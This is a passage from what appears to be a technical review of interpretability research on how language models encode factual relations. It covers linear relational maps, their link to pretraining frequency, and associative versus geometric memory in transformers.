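A faithful map might still only mimic the model's computation from the outside. To test whether the model relies on the directions that the map picks out, Hernandez and colleagues reverse the map and edit the subject's hidden state. If the model's answer is o and they want o′, the required change is:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that discards information. In the invented example, changing the answer from France to Spain means changing the output by (3, −2) − (3, 2) = (0, −4). The pseudo-inverse turns this into a change of (−2, 0) to the city's vector. Lyon's vector moves from (1, −1) to (−1, −1), which represents a Spanish city that isn't a capital.

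In a real model, W has many weak components that are mostly noise, and inverting them would magnify the noise. Hernandez and colleagues therefore keep only the strongest components, typically between 60 and 240 out of 4,096. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the model's most likely token. In one case they changed Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, using Cat Stevens as the source of the new answer, and the model then wrote that Davis played "guitar live with his band".

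Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, and the success rate was higher than the faithfulness for almost every relation. For landmarks and their countries, edit success was 68% and faithfulness was 36%. The gap makes sense if an edit only has to push the hidden state far enough in roughly the right direction, whereas a faithful map must predict the answer by itself. The two measures were still strongly correlated across relations, at 0.84, although Hernandez and colleagues had picked the layer and number of components that made edits most successful.

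These edits are real interventions, but they don't show how much else changes. The change Δs estimates the difference between two subjects, and the edits did about as well as replacing the hidden state of "Miles Davis" with that of "Cat Stevens". An edit would pass the test whether it changed only one link or made Miles Davis resemble Cat Stevens in every respect. To tell which happened, one would have to test the edited model on another fact about Davis, such as his birthplace.

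### Frequent facts and linear maps

Frequency may explain much of the difference between capitals and chief executives. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated maps for 24 of the factual relations in GPT-J and in two sizes of OLMo. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence in a corpus of about two trillion tokens. They did this for eight saved copies of the model from different stages of training.

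The logarithm of a relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with the success rate of edits. Counts of the subjects or the objects alone were weaker predictors, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.59. The mean success rate was above 90% once the average count passed about 1,100 joint appearances for GPT-J, 2,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 4,400 for the 1-billion-parameter one. These thresholds were the same early and late in training, so a relation that had reached the required count after 41 billion tokens usually had a good map by then.

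Linearity and recall mostly rise together, but not always. OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation of 84% of stars when given five examples, while edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model had some way of recalling these facts that a single linear map doesn't capture. At an earlier stage of training, edits to the relation between foods and countries succeeded 65% of the time, but the model recalled the correct answer only 42% of the time.

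Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the maps to estimate how often an object occurred in the training text. Their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, far better than estimates based only on the model's accuracy and confidence. Some were much further off, though. For the constellation of the star Arcturus, their method predicted almost a million occurrences when the true number was 2,817.

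These results tie the linear-map view closely to the correlation view, because the statistic that best predicts a good map is how often two terms occur together, regardless of what the text says about them. But the evidence is a correlation across 24 relations, and the frequent relations differ from the rare ones in other ways. For example, capitals are common in text, but there are also few of them. We would need to train models on text with altered frequencies to find out whether frequency itself makes a relation linear.

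### Why next-token prediction might favour linear structure

There are also theoretical reasons to expect linear structure. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified language in which every token reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royalty and gender. Each combination of concepts has its own token. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

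As in a real language model, the probability of a token depends on the dot product of a context vector f and the token's output vector g. Jiang and colleagues call a concept linear if changing it always moves the output vector in the same direction. If gender is linear, the difference between the output vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

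Their first argument is about odds. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

log [p(king) / p(queen)] = f · (g_king − g_queen)

Suppose that whenever the context leaves gender open, the male word is 1.5 times as likely as the female one, for royal and ordinary words alike. Then f · (g_king − g_queen) and f · (g_man − g_woman) both equal log 1.5, for every such context. Subtracting one from the other gives

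f · [(g_king − g_queen) − (g_man − g_woman)] = 0

so the two differences are identical in every direction that these contexts can detect. This holds if the concepts are statistically independent, which is much the same assumption that Korchinski and colleagues used to explain word2vec analogies. Jiang and colleagues admit that it is too strict for real language.

The second argument doesn't need matching odds. If the context has settled that the ruler is female, "king" should have zero probability. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" further apart, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's analysis. The difference vector for each pair of words has to solve the same problem, which is to have a positive dot product with the contexts for one gender and a negative one with the contexts for the other. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting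 weights in small steps, leads every pair towards the same solution, so the differences become parallel.

The proof covers only a small part of next-token prediction. It uses two contexts, which determine one concept and leave all the others open, and it holds the context vectors fixed. A second proof lets the context vectors change but requires the vectors to start perpendicular and equal in length. In simulations without these restrictions, with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between the differences for one concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2, a Meta model from 2023, by comparing the differences between vectors of translated sentences with the differences between vectors of translated words. Differences for the same pair of languages tended to align better than unrelated ones, but much less closely than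 in the simulations.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* relaxes two of the assumptions. Concepts can have more than two values, and different combinations of concepts can produce the same token. Under what the paper calls mild conditions, a model trained to predict the next token learns representations that are approximately

h ≈ A · log p(concepts | context)

where A is an invertible matrix. In other words, the hidden state contains the logarithms of the probabilities of each concept, mixed together in a way that a linear probe can undo. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", one could read off that royalty is nearly certain and gender is not. The paper reports support for this result from simulations and from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families of models.

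Both theories predict that a model will represent properties of a context along consistent directions. They don't address relations between entities, but such directions are enough to explain many of the maps that Hernandez and colleagues found. If the hidden state of "Lyon" has a direction for its country, and the output vectors of countries vary along some other direction, then a matrix can convert one into the other, as in the invented example. The same matrix would work on anything that has a country, such as a city, a dish or a landmark. The theories therefore support linear maps but give no reason to expect a separate map for each relation.

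### Properties of whole sentences

A more recent test on newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, fits this expectation. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked the models about sentences from four datasets: which of 20 languages a sentence was in, whether its tense was past, present or future, whether it expressed a fact or an opinion, and whether it was true. They then trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer from the hidden state of the sentence without the question.

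Faithfulness compares only the most likely answer, and this test is stricter. If p is the model's probability for an answer y and q is the probe's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

summed over the possible answers. It is zero only if all the probabilities match. Suppose the model gives past, present and future probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the probe gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both choose "past", so a comparison of top answers would find perfect agreement, but the divergence is 0.09.

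In the middle layer of Llama, the probe came very close for three of the properties, with a divergence of 0.06 for language, 0.02 for tense and 0.04 for truth. The divergences for a probe trained on shuffled hidden states were 2.04, 0.57 and 0.49. In Gemma, the probe matched the model's most likely answer well for tense and truth, but its divergence for language was 2.19. Gemma also gave almost the same answer to every question about opinions, so its apparent linearity there is weak evidence of a linear map.

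Valer and colleagues also adapted the Jacobian method to their task. It came close to their own probe on truth but failed on the other three properties. This is further evidence that the original method can miss linear structure. However, the two methods needed different prompts, and some failures occurred because the model kept giving the same answer to the Jacobian method's prompt. Their probe also had thousands of training sentences, whereas the Jacobian method had five examples. Valer and colleagues didn't edit any hidden states, so their results show what the sentences' representations contain but not whether the models use it.

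The study calls these properties relations, but they aren't links in a knowledge graph. The tense of a sentence isn't another entity, and the probe chooses from at most 20 fixed answers. The study is good evidence that a model often represents properties linearly before anyone asks about them. It doesn't show whether models also represent specific relations between entities this way.

### One map applied to another relation's subjects

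Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The map from foods to countries should also work on landmarks if it extracts the country that something is associated with, but not if it encodes where a food comes from. They scored each map by how often it gave the true object, whereas faithfulness was originally defined as agreement with the model.

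The original 47 relations have little in common, and most maps worked best on their own relation's subjects, though some scored above 0.7 on the subjects of other relations. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations, many of which deliberately overlap. These maps fell into groups that worked on each other's subjects, such as those for relations whose answer is a country and those for relations whose answer is an opposite. Three maps for the stereotyped gender of occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics were nearly interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65. The map for occupations did better on characteristics than the map for characteristics did. The groups also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

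Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are property extractors, though some appear to do something simpler. One block contained relations in which the answer is part of the question, such as a theorem named after a mathematician, so the map only needs to copy the subject. The map from words to their first letters also worked on superlatives, probably because "greatest" and "great" often begin with the same token. Relations that seem similar to people don't always share a map. Those about age had almost nothing in common, and those about gender split into one block for names and another for roles.

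The overlap suggests that a model may not need a separate matrix for each relation, and Christ and colleagues tested how far they could compress the collection. Stored separately, the 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million parameters. The compressed version shares most of its parameters between relations:

Wᵣ = Pₒ (r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … + rₖTₖ) Pₛ

The matrix Pₛ reduces the subject's vector to a few coordinates, and Pₒ expands the result to full size. Between these two steps are a few small matrices T, which every relation shares. Relations differ only in the weights r₁ to rₖ, which determine how to mix the small matrices. With 50 coordinates on each side and eight small matrices, one of the sizes tested, the whole collection needs about 460,000 parameters. Versions with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the separate matrices, which averaged 0.41.

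This comparison favors the compressed version, because Christ and colleagues trained it on correct answers, whereas the separate matrices came from eight examples each. A fairer test uses subjects that the compressed maps weren't trained on. On those subjects, the average score for the set of 79 relations was 0.42, a modest improvement over the 0.30 from always guessing the relation's most common answer.

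In a harder test, the compressed model receives a description of a relation that was missing from the training set and has to produce a map for it. It did better than always giving the most common answer for 15 of 20 relations, but it succeeded only when the new relation was so close to an old one that their maps were already interchangeable. Its maps could reflect that a new relation was about countries, but not what was specific to that relation.

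Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (October 2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They built a readout of what a subject's hidden state contains, without using any information about the relation, and measured how highly it ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B, this score correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's map. They infer that a good map depends largely on what the subject's representation already contains. They also argue that the field needs new datasets, partly because first tokens such as "University" are uninformative and models confuse obscure actors with better-known things that share their surname.

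The relation still matters. Paris, the euro and French may all be easy to read from the hidden state of "France", but a readout that ignores the relation can't select the euro when the prompt is about the currency. However, selecting a currency rather than a city only requires the model to distinguish between types of answer, which is much less than a knowledge graph does.

### What would show that a map encodes a relation

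The decisive cases are those where two relations link one subject to different objects of the same type. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but its largest city is Sydney. A map that only extracts an important city of a country can't get both right. If the map for capitals gave Canberra and the map for largest cities gave Sydney, and the same happened for other countries not used to estimate the maps, the maps would have to contain something specific to each relation. High overall scores aren't enough to show this, because in countries such as France, Spain and Chile the capital is also the largest city.

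The existing data contain one comparison of this kind, between a map for the colour of a fruit's outside and a map for the colour of its inside. Christ and colleagues found that the two maps did about equally well when swapped. This suggests that both extract a colour that goes with the fruit, though the scores were only about 0.3 and some fruits are the same colour inside and out.

Arithmetic gives a different result. Christ and colleagues trained their compressed model on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", then tested it on additions and subtractions it hadn't seen, where it scored 0.96 on average. The subject alone can't determine the answer, because 13 leads to 19 under "number plus 6" and to 10 under "number minus 3". When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the relations with random vectors, the model could still memorise its training examples but did far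 worse on new ones. So linear maps can encode relations, at least where the relations form a regular series and the subjects have a natural order. But these maps came from training on correct answers, so we can't conclude that GPT-J adds numbers this way.

Showing that the model itself keeps such relations separate would require an edit. One could use the map for capitals to make Sydney the capital of Australia, then ask the model for the country's largest city, currency and continent. If only the capital changed, the edit would have altered one link, but if the currency also changed, the edit would have replaced Australia with something closer to another country.

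## Whether facts are stored as separate entries or as a map of entities

A linear map can read "France" from the hidden state of "Paris" only if an earlier part of the model has put that information there. The information could come from an associative memory in the weights (the lookup account) or from the way training has arranged the entities' vectors (the geometric account). Small transformers can store facts either way, but it is much less clear how large pretrained models store them.

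### MLP layers as lookup tables

The lookup account comes from a way of reading the MLP layers. If we ignore constant offsets, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each internal unit i has two vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The better x matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to the hidden state. A single unit could store a triple this way. Its key would match a vector that represents both "Paris" and "capital of", and its value would raise the score of "France".

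In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled ten of the 4,096 units in each layer of a trained 16-layer model. For each unit, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to describe what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. Units in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while units in the upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows. One unit in the tenth layer responded to passages about belonging to something, including a team, a delegation and a list of films. That looks like a "part of" relation, but an entry for a fact would also need a particular subject and object.

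The values fit the lookup account less well. Geva and colleagues used each value to rank the words in the vocabulary, then checked whether the top word was the one that came next in the passage that activated the unit most strongly. It almost never was in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but still low. A typical input also activated hundreds of units per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its units. Predictions therefore usually come from many units together. Researchers still use the key-value description, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but we shouldn't take it to mean that each fact has its own unit.

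Interventions provide more direct evidence. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues summarise work from 2022 in which Meng and others used causal interventions to identify the middle-layer MLPs as the main store of links between subjects and their attributes. Meng and others also changed individual facts through targeted weight updates. These results show which part of the model matters for recall, but not how the facts are stored. Disrupting the MLP would disrupt recall even if the facts were in the subject's vector and the MLP only picked out the relevant one.

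### How one matrix can store many facts

Associative memory is the mathematical version of the lookup account, and it doesn't require a unit for each fact. Give every entity a random vector of length 1. To store n facts, each with a subject vector s and an object vector o, add up one matrix per fact:

W = o₁s₁ᵀ + o₂s₂ᵀ + … + oₙsₙᵀ

Multiplying W by the first subject gives

Ws₁ = o₁(s₁ · s₁) + o₂(s₂ · s₁) + … + oₙ(sₙ · s₁)

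The first dot product is 1, and the rest are close to zero because random vectors with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 coordinates, a typical dot product is about 0.016. If W stores only Paris → France and Madrid → Spain, multiplying it by the vector for Paris gives the vector for France plus about 0.016 times the vector for Spain, which is very close to the vector for France.

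Adding (Chile − France)Parisᵀ to W edits one fact, changing the answer for Paris from France to Chile. The result for Madrid changes by only about 0.016 times the difference between the Chile and France vectors, so the edit barely affects other facts.

Interference grows as facts are added to the table. If each object belongs to only a few facts, most of the unwanted contributions to a wrong answer's score are products of two small dot products. Each product is about 1/d in size, where d is the number of coordinates, and the signs are random, so n of them add up to roughly √n/d. For 100,000 facts and 4,096 coordinates, this is about 0.08, compared with 1 for the right answer. The interference becomes as large as the right answer's score only when n approaches d², or about 17 million facts.

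Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved a capacity of this kind in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). Roughly, an MLP layer with fixed random embeddings and at least d² adjustable weights can store about d² associations. To store R relations for each of N subjects, the number of weights has to grow about as fast as the number of facts, N × R.

The entries can also have different weights. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a version by Bietti and others in which each entry's weight is the logarithm of the probability that one token follows another. Looking up a token then returns a score for each token that might come next. A lookup table can therefore store co-occurrence statistics as easily as facts, so the lookup account is compatible with the correlation view.

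Such a table has a clear weakness as a knowledge graph, because each entry works in only one direction. If the table maps Paris to France, multiplying W by the vector for France doesn't give Paris unless the table also contains the reverse entry. This would fit the reversal curse, in which models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other. The table can distinguish between relations only if the vector that the model looks up represents the relation as well as the subject.

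### How a map can relate nodes that never occur together

A path of four nodes, a–b–c–d, is enough to show the geometric alternative. Suppose that training only ever shows neighbouring pairs, so a never occurs with c or d. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 everywhere else:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
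| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two largest eigenvalues of this matrix are 1.62 and 0.62. As with the word associations, multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates, here two for every node:

| Node | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector | Node's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.37 | 0.60 | (0.47, 0.47) |
| b | 0.60 | 0.37 | (0.77, 0.29) |
| c | 0.60 | −0.37 | (0.77, −0.29) |
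| d | 0.37 | −0.60 | (0.47, −0.47) |

The second eigenvector orders the nodes along the path. The dot products of a with b, c and d are 0.50, 0.22 and 0, so they fall with distance, even though the adjacency matrix has the same entry for a and c as for a and d. The vectors contain information about the whole path that no single training example provided.

This happens because the eigenvectors of a matrix A are also the eigenvectors of its powers. Each entry of A³ is the number of three-step walks between two nodes, which is 1 for a and d. Cubing the eigenvalues makes the large ones dominate, so the leading eigenvectors contain most of the information about longer routes.

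The effect depends on leaving out or at least weakening the other two eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are −0.62 and −1.62. Including them in full would restore the original matrix with all its zeros. Without them, the dot products wrongly link b to itself more strongly (0.67) than to its real neighbours (0.50). Networks usually learn to suppress such self-links.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues define the two kinds of memory by how a model scores node v as a neighbour of node u. In its simplest form, an associative memory computes Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the vectors Φ are arbitrary and the matrix W contains the links. A geometric memory computes Φ(u) · Φ(v), so the vectors themselves have to contain the links. That dot product is the same in both directions and doesn't include a label for the relation, so this simple kind of map lacks the directed, labelled links of a knowledge graph.

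### Finding paths that training never showed

To test whether transformers build such maps, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used path-star graphs, which have a root and many separate paths of equal length leading out from it. One of their graphs had 10,000 paths with five nodes each beyond the root, or about 50,000 nodes. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to predict a neighbour of any given node, which covered every link in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also trained it to write out the path from the root when given the last node. They then tested it on the other paths, for which the training had included every link but never a whole path.

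The difficult step is choosing the first node after the root, where a guess would be right only once in 10,000 tries. After that, a stored link connects each node to the next. To choose the first node with a lookup table, a model would have to trace the path back from its end, one link at a time, without writing out the intermediate steps. A partly correct sequence of lookups does no better than a wrong one, so gradient descent has no signal to follow toward the correct sequence. The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially with the length of the path.

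Yet the model learned the task, even when it was trained on only the first step of each path and so got no help from later steps. With this training, its accuracy on unseen paths was as high as 100% in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, had similar results. When the links were in the prompt instead of the weights, transformers did no better than chance, even on graphs with only 2 to 20 paths.

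In the model's embeddings, the vector for the last node of a path was closer to the vector for the first node of that path than to the vectors for the first nodes of other paths. This suggests that the model chose the root's neighbour that best matched the end of the path, which takes one comparison however long the path is.

This arrangement also appeared when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a model only on individual links. When they then trained it on the first step of paths, its accuracy on unseen paths became high but soon fell sharply. They attribute the fall to further training damaging stored knowledge. The brief success still suggests that learning links alone had produced a useful map.

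In a control experiment, Noroozizadeh and colleagues fixed the embeddings at random values and trained the rest of the model. This version failed even after 50,000 passes through the data, whereas the ordinary model started to improve within a few thousand. This is the best evidence that the map matters, but fixing the embeddings also leaves the model with far fewer adjustable weights. The researchers call the result preliminary, and it doesn't prove that a lookup table can't learn chains.

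On the large graphs, the model needed training on links in both directions. With only links that led away from the root, it struggled to write paths either way. With only links that led back, it had some success writing paths from the end to the root but failed in the harder direction, from the root to the end. On small graphs, the model still formed a map when trained on links in only one direction, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues aren't sure whether the reverse links help it build the map or retrieve information from it.

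These graphs are much simpler than a knowledge graph because each node is a single token and there is only one relation. Since a link is a pair of tokens that occur together, the map comes from co-occurrence. In a harder version, where paths branched at every step, the model still beat chance but did much worse when the test branches did not overlap with the training paths.

### Why the preference for a map is unexplained

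The circular arrangement of months in word vectors depended on compression and on redundant evidence about seasons. Neither condition held for the path-star graphs, because the models had enough room for a lookup table and nobody could predict one link of a graph from the others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the map and rejected all of them.

The researchers ruled out the path-finding task as the cause of the map, because training on links alone was enough to produce one. Lack of space couldn't explain the map either, because the same networks learned every link on small graphs when frozen embeddings forced them to use a lookup table. The map also wasn't easier to find. In a wide network, gradient descent built a lookup table in two steps but took about 100 to build a map.

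The fourth explanation was that the map might be a shorter description of the data. A lookup table stores every link and a map stores every node's coordinates, so a map saves space when there are many more links than nodes. In a path-star graph or a cycle, the numbers of links and nodes are almost equal, and the map is, if anything, longer. For example, a cycle of 15 nodes takes about 59 bits to store as a list of links in one direction and about 87 bits as positions in two dimensions.

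Noroozizadeh and colleagues made more progress with a simpler model that has only embeddings, so it can't form an ordinary lookup table. They gave each node 100 coordinates, more than there were nodes, but training still gradually removed the lower eigenvectors until a few leading ones remained. They have a partial mathematical account of this process, but it doesn't explain why a transformer would build a map when it could use a lookup table. The maps in their transformers were also less tidy than those in the simpler model, and they suspect that transformers use a mixture of map and lookup table.

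Training settings can affect whether a network builds a map or a lookup table. On a 15-node cycle, a small network whose embeddings started close to zero built a map without any help. When the embeddings started with much larger random values and the learning rate was low, the same network built a pure lookup table. With a higher learning rate, or penalties on large weights, it built a map again. We therefore can't assume that every transformer tends to build a map, and nobody has measured which outcome the settings used for large models favour.

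### Subjects as sums of their attributes

Ravfogel and colleagues study a kind of geometric memory with labelled relations. In their setting, each of N subjects has one attribute for each of R relations, and the model must name the attribute given a subject and a relation. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this by storing the facts in the subjects' embeddings and none in the MLP.

Take France, with its capital, currency and language as relations 1 to 3. The embedding of France consists of three blocks and a zero, and the embedding of "currency" is empty except for its number:

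France = (v_Paris, v_euro, v_French, 0)

currency = (0, 0, 0, 2)

Attention adds them together, giving (v_Paris, v_euro, v_French, 2). The MLP then needs to keep the second block and discard the others. For block ℓ and relation j, it computes a penalty p = 2|j − ℓ|, which here is 2, 0 and 2. It then replaces each number z in the block with

ReLU(z − p) − ReLU(−z − p)

All the numbers in the blocks are 1 or −1. If p is 0, this formula leaves z unchanged, and if p is 2 or more, both terms are zero. The blocks then add up to v_euro. The MLP contains no information about France or the euro, and it would work equally well for any other country.

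The construction needs 6R log₂N + 1 numbers per embedding, where R is the number of relations and N is the number of subjects. With 16 relations and 4,096 subjects, that is 1,153 numbers, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. Every subject still needs its own vector, so the total space the facts take up doesn't shrink much. But much of that storage moves from the MLP to the embeddings, so the MLP no longer has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

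Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts to see whether gradient descent finds a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, the models learned every fact once each embedding had 128 numbers. With frozen random embeddings, they needed 512 for 16 relations. In a second experiment with 8 relations, the required embedding size grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained, and much faster when they were frozen.

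A trained model can add the attribute vectors together instead of keeping them in separate blocks, as long as a different linear map can extract each attribute. Such maps recovered the attributes of held-out subjects almost perfectly from learned embeddings, but did no better than chance on frozen ones. The researchers also used the maps in reverse to replace one attribute of a subject. This changed the model's answer for that relation and left its answers for the other relations mostly the same. The experiment tested a possibility that Hernandez and colleagues' edits to Miles Davis did not, but it used random facts and a model with only one layer.

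The strongest evidence comes from swapping all the facts at once. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, drew a new set of random facts and calculated subject embeddings from which the existing maps would extract the new attributes. With these embeddings, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. An MLP that had memorised the old facts couldn't have done this. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a model trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy was close to chance.

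The two kinds of memory also make different mistakes. If embeddings are too small to keep a subject's attributes apart, a model should often find the right subject but return the wrong attribute, for example by giving France's capital when the question is about its currency. Comparing models with similar accuracy shows this:

| Embeddings | Numbers per embedding | Accuracy | Errors naming another attribute of the same subject |
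|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

Only 0.37% of random errors would fall into this category. When the learned model with 48 numbers got a question wrong, the right answer was typically its third choice out of 4,096. Ravfogel and colleagues note that some factual errors in language models, such as confusing one capital with another, look similar. They haven't tested whether the cause is the same, and confusing two capitals would be a mistake about the subject, not the relation.

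### What chained questions cost

A subject's embedding can contain its own attributes without containing its attributes' attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues study queries that chain k relations, such as "the mother of the wife of x", where k is 2. With R relations, each subject has Rᵏ possible chains, so 16 relations and four steps give 65,536. They compare three ways to answer, with sizes up to constant factors:

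| Method | Layers | Numbers per embedding | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each step in the MLPs | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| Store the answers to all chains in the embedding | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

The last method uses chain of thought, in which the model writes down each intermediate answer and so turns it back into a token. Once the model has written the name of x's wife, it can look up her embedding, which encodes who her mother is. Each step is then as easy as answering a single question. A model that has to answer immediately can't look up the wife's embedding, so it needs another source for the information about her.

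Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that, without chain of thought, a model needs many bits in either its embeddings or its other weights to answer every chain correctly, because it has to distinguish between an enormous number of possible sets of facts. Their lower bound nearly matches the sizes that the first two methods require, but it leaves a gap for embeddings of intermediate size.

In experiments with 2,048 subjects and embeddings of 256 numbers, models with chain of thought and learned embeddings were almost perfect even with 16 relations and four steps. Without chain of thought, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. With frozen embeddings, nearly every combination failed. These models had only one layer, and the table's two methods without chain of thought need one layer per step, so a deep model might do better.

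These results seem to conflict with those of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, whose transformers handled long chains without writing out intermediate steps, but the two studies use different kinds of facts. In a path-star graph, every node belongs to one path, so a model can use a single shared position to answer a question about any distance along it. Ravfogel and colleagues use random facts, where x's attributes don't help predict those of x's wife, so the model has no shared position to use.

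"Geometric" therefore covers two different kinds of storage. In a path-star graph, the embeddings work like a map, and a node's position reflects its distance from nodes it never occurred with. With random facts, a subject's embedding encodes the subject's own attributes. The model can follow labelled links from the subject to the right object, which makes this kind of storage closer to a set of triples. But the facts are still separate, and chaining them requires another lookup. Real knowledge lies between these extremes. Cities in one country share a continent, a currency and usually a language, while the names of people's mothers follow almost no pattern.

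### The evidence from pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linearly readable attributes in pretrained models, using T-REx, which matches Wikipedia text with triples from Wikidata. They tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, and kept only the facts each model seemed to have learned. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the subject's hidden state. They measured Hits@1, the share of cases in which the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary.

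At the best layer, Hits@1 was between 0.53 and 0.55, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for always guessing the most common answer. The probes did best on the languages a person speaks, scoring about 0.85 in all three models. For place of birth, they scored 0.30 in the smaller Llama model and 0.35 in the larger one. A person's name is often a clue to their probable language but rarely to the city they were born in, so some of the probes' success may come from guesses based on names rather than stored facts about individuals.

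The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the models and less well on the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the layers gradually enrich the subject's hidden state, which makes sense for names of several tokens. They found the opposite pattern in a one-layer transformer they trained on about 184,000 sentences that stated facts about people, companies and other entities. Probes scored 0.71 on its embeddings and only 0.52 after the layer.

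The difference leaves open how large models store facts. If the attributes of Paris only become easy to read in later layers, the earlier layers must have added some of them, possibly from a lookup table in their MLPs. Probes would then find the attributes together in the middle of the model, even though they were stored as separate entries in an associative memory. The probes would give the same results if the early layers instead worked out the attributes from a map of entities. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

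Noroozizadeh and colleagues didn't test pretrained models, and they consider extending their results from graphs to natural language far from trivial. They also don't know how to separate the two kinds of memory in a network with many layers. So all the causal evidence for geometric storage comes from small models and artificial facts, while the evidence from large models fits both accounts.

A better test would teach a pretrained model a network of facts that it couldn't have seen before or guessed. One could invent several hundred towns and continue training an open model on passages about them, mixed with ordinary text. Each passage would state one link, such as which town comes next along a road, and no passage would mention two towns that weren't directly linked. If the model built a map, the hidden states of two towns should be less similar the further apart the towns are, even when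 the two had never appeared together. If it built only a lookup table, one might be able to identify a town's direct neighbours from its hidden state, but not its distance from other towns.

Researchers would then have to intervene on the model to show that it used the map. They could shift a town's hidden state towards a distant part of the network and ask the model which towns lie several stops away. If the model relied on the map, its answers should change to fit the new location, including its answers about towns that the edit didn't target. Researchers could also change the MLP weights for a single link. This should distort neighbouring links if the model stores them together in a map, but barely affect them if it stores each link separately, as in a lookup table. Adding a second relation between the same towns, such as which town supplies another with water, would show whether the model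 keeps a separate structure for each relation or only stores which towns go together.

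## Whether category trees are encoded as such or follow from co-occurrence

Categories are a good place to look for a map of concepts inside a model. A knowledge graph would store the fact that birds are animals as a triple, (bird, kind of, animal). Many such facts together form a tree, in which owls are nearer to fish than to daisies. Researchers have found arrangements that resemble this tree in several language models, but it is less clear whether they reflect how a model uses categories or simply follow from which words occur together.

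Most of this research relies on WordNet, a database of English that links nouns to more general nouns. A small branch looks like this:

- organism
  - plant
    - flower
    - tree
  - animal
    - bird
    - fish

The links have a direction, since every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird.

### Categories as directions in the output layer

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) look for categories among a model's output vectors. They count one category as subordinate to another if all of its words also belong to the other. For example, mammals are subordinate to animals because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal.

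Under their strict definition of a category's vector, adding the vector for "animal" to the final hidden state must make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of different kinds of animal. It also must not change the relative probability of anything that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in French or English.

Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with the "animal" vector. If the dot product were 1.5 for "dog" and 1 for "owl", adding the vector twice would multiply the odds of "dog" against "owl" by e, or about 2.7, so the vector would partly represent dogs. With a suitable choice of origin, the dot product is zero for every word outside the category.

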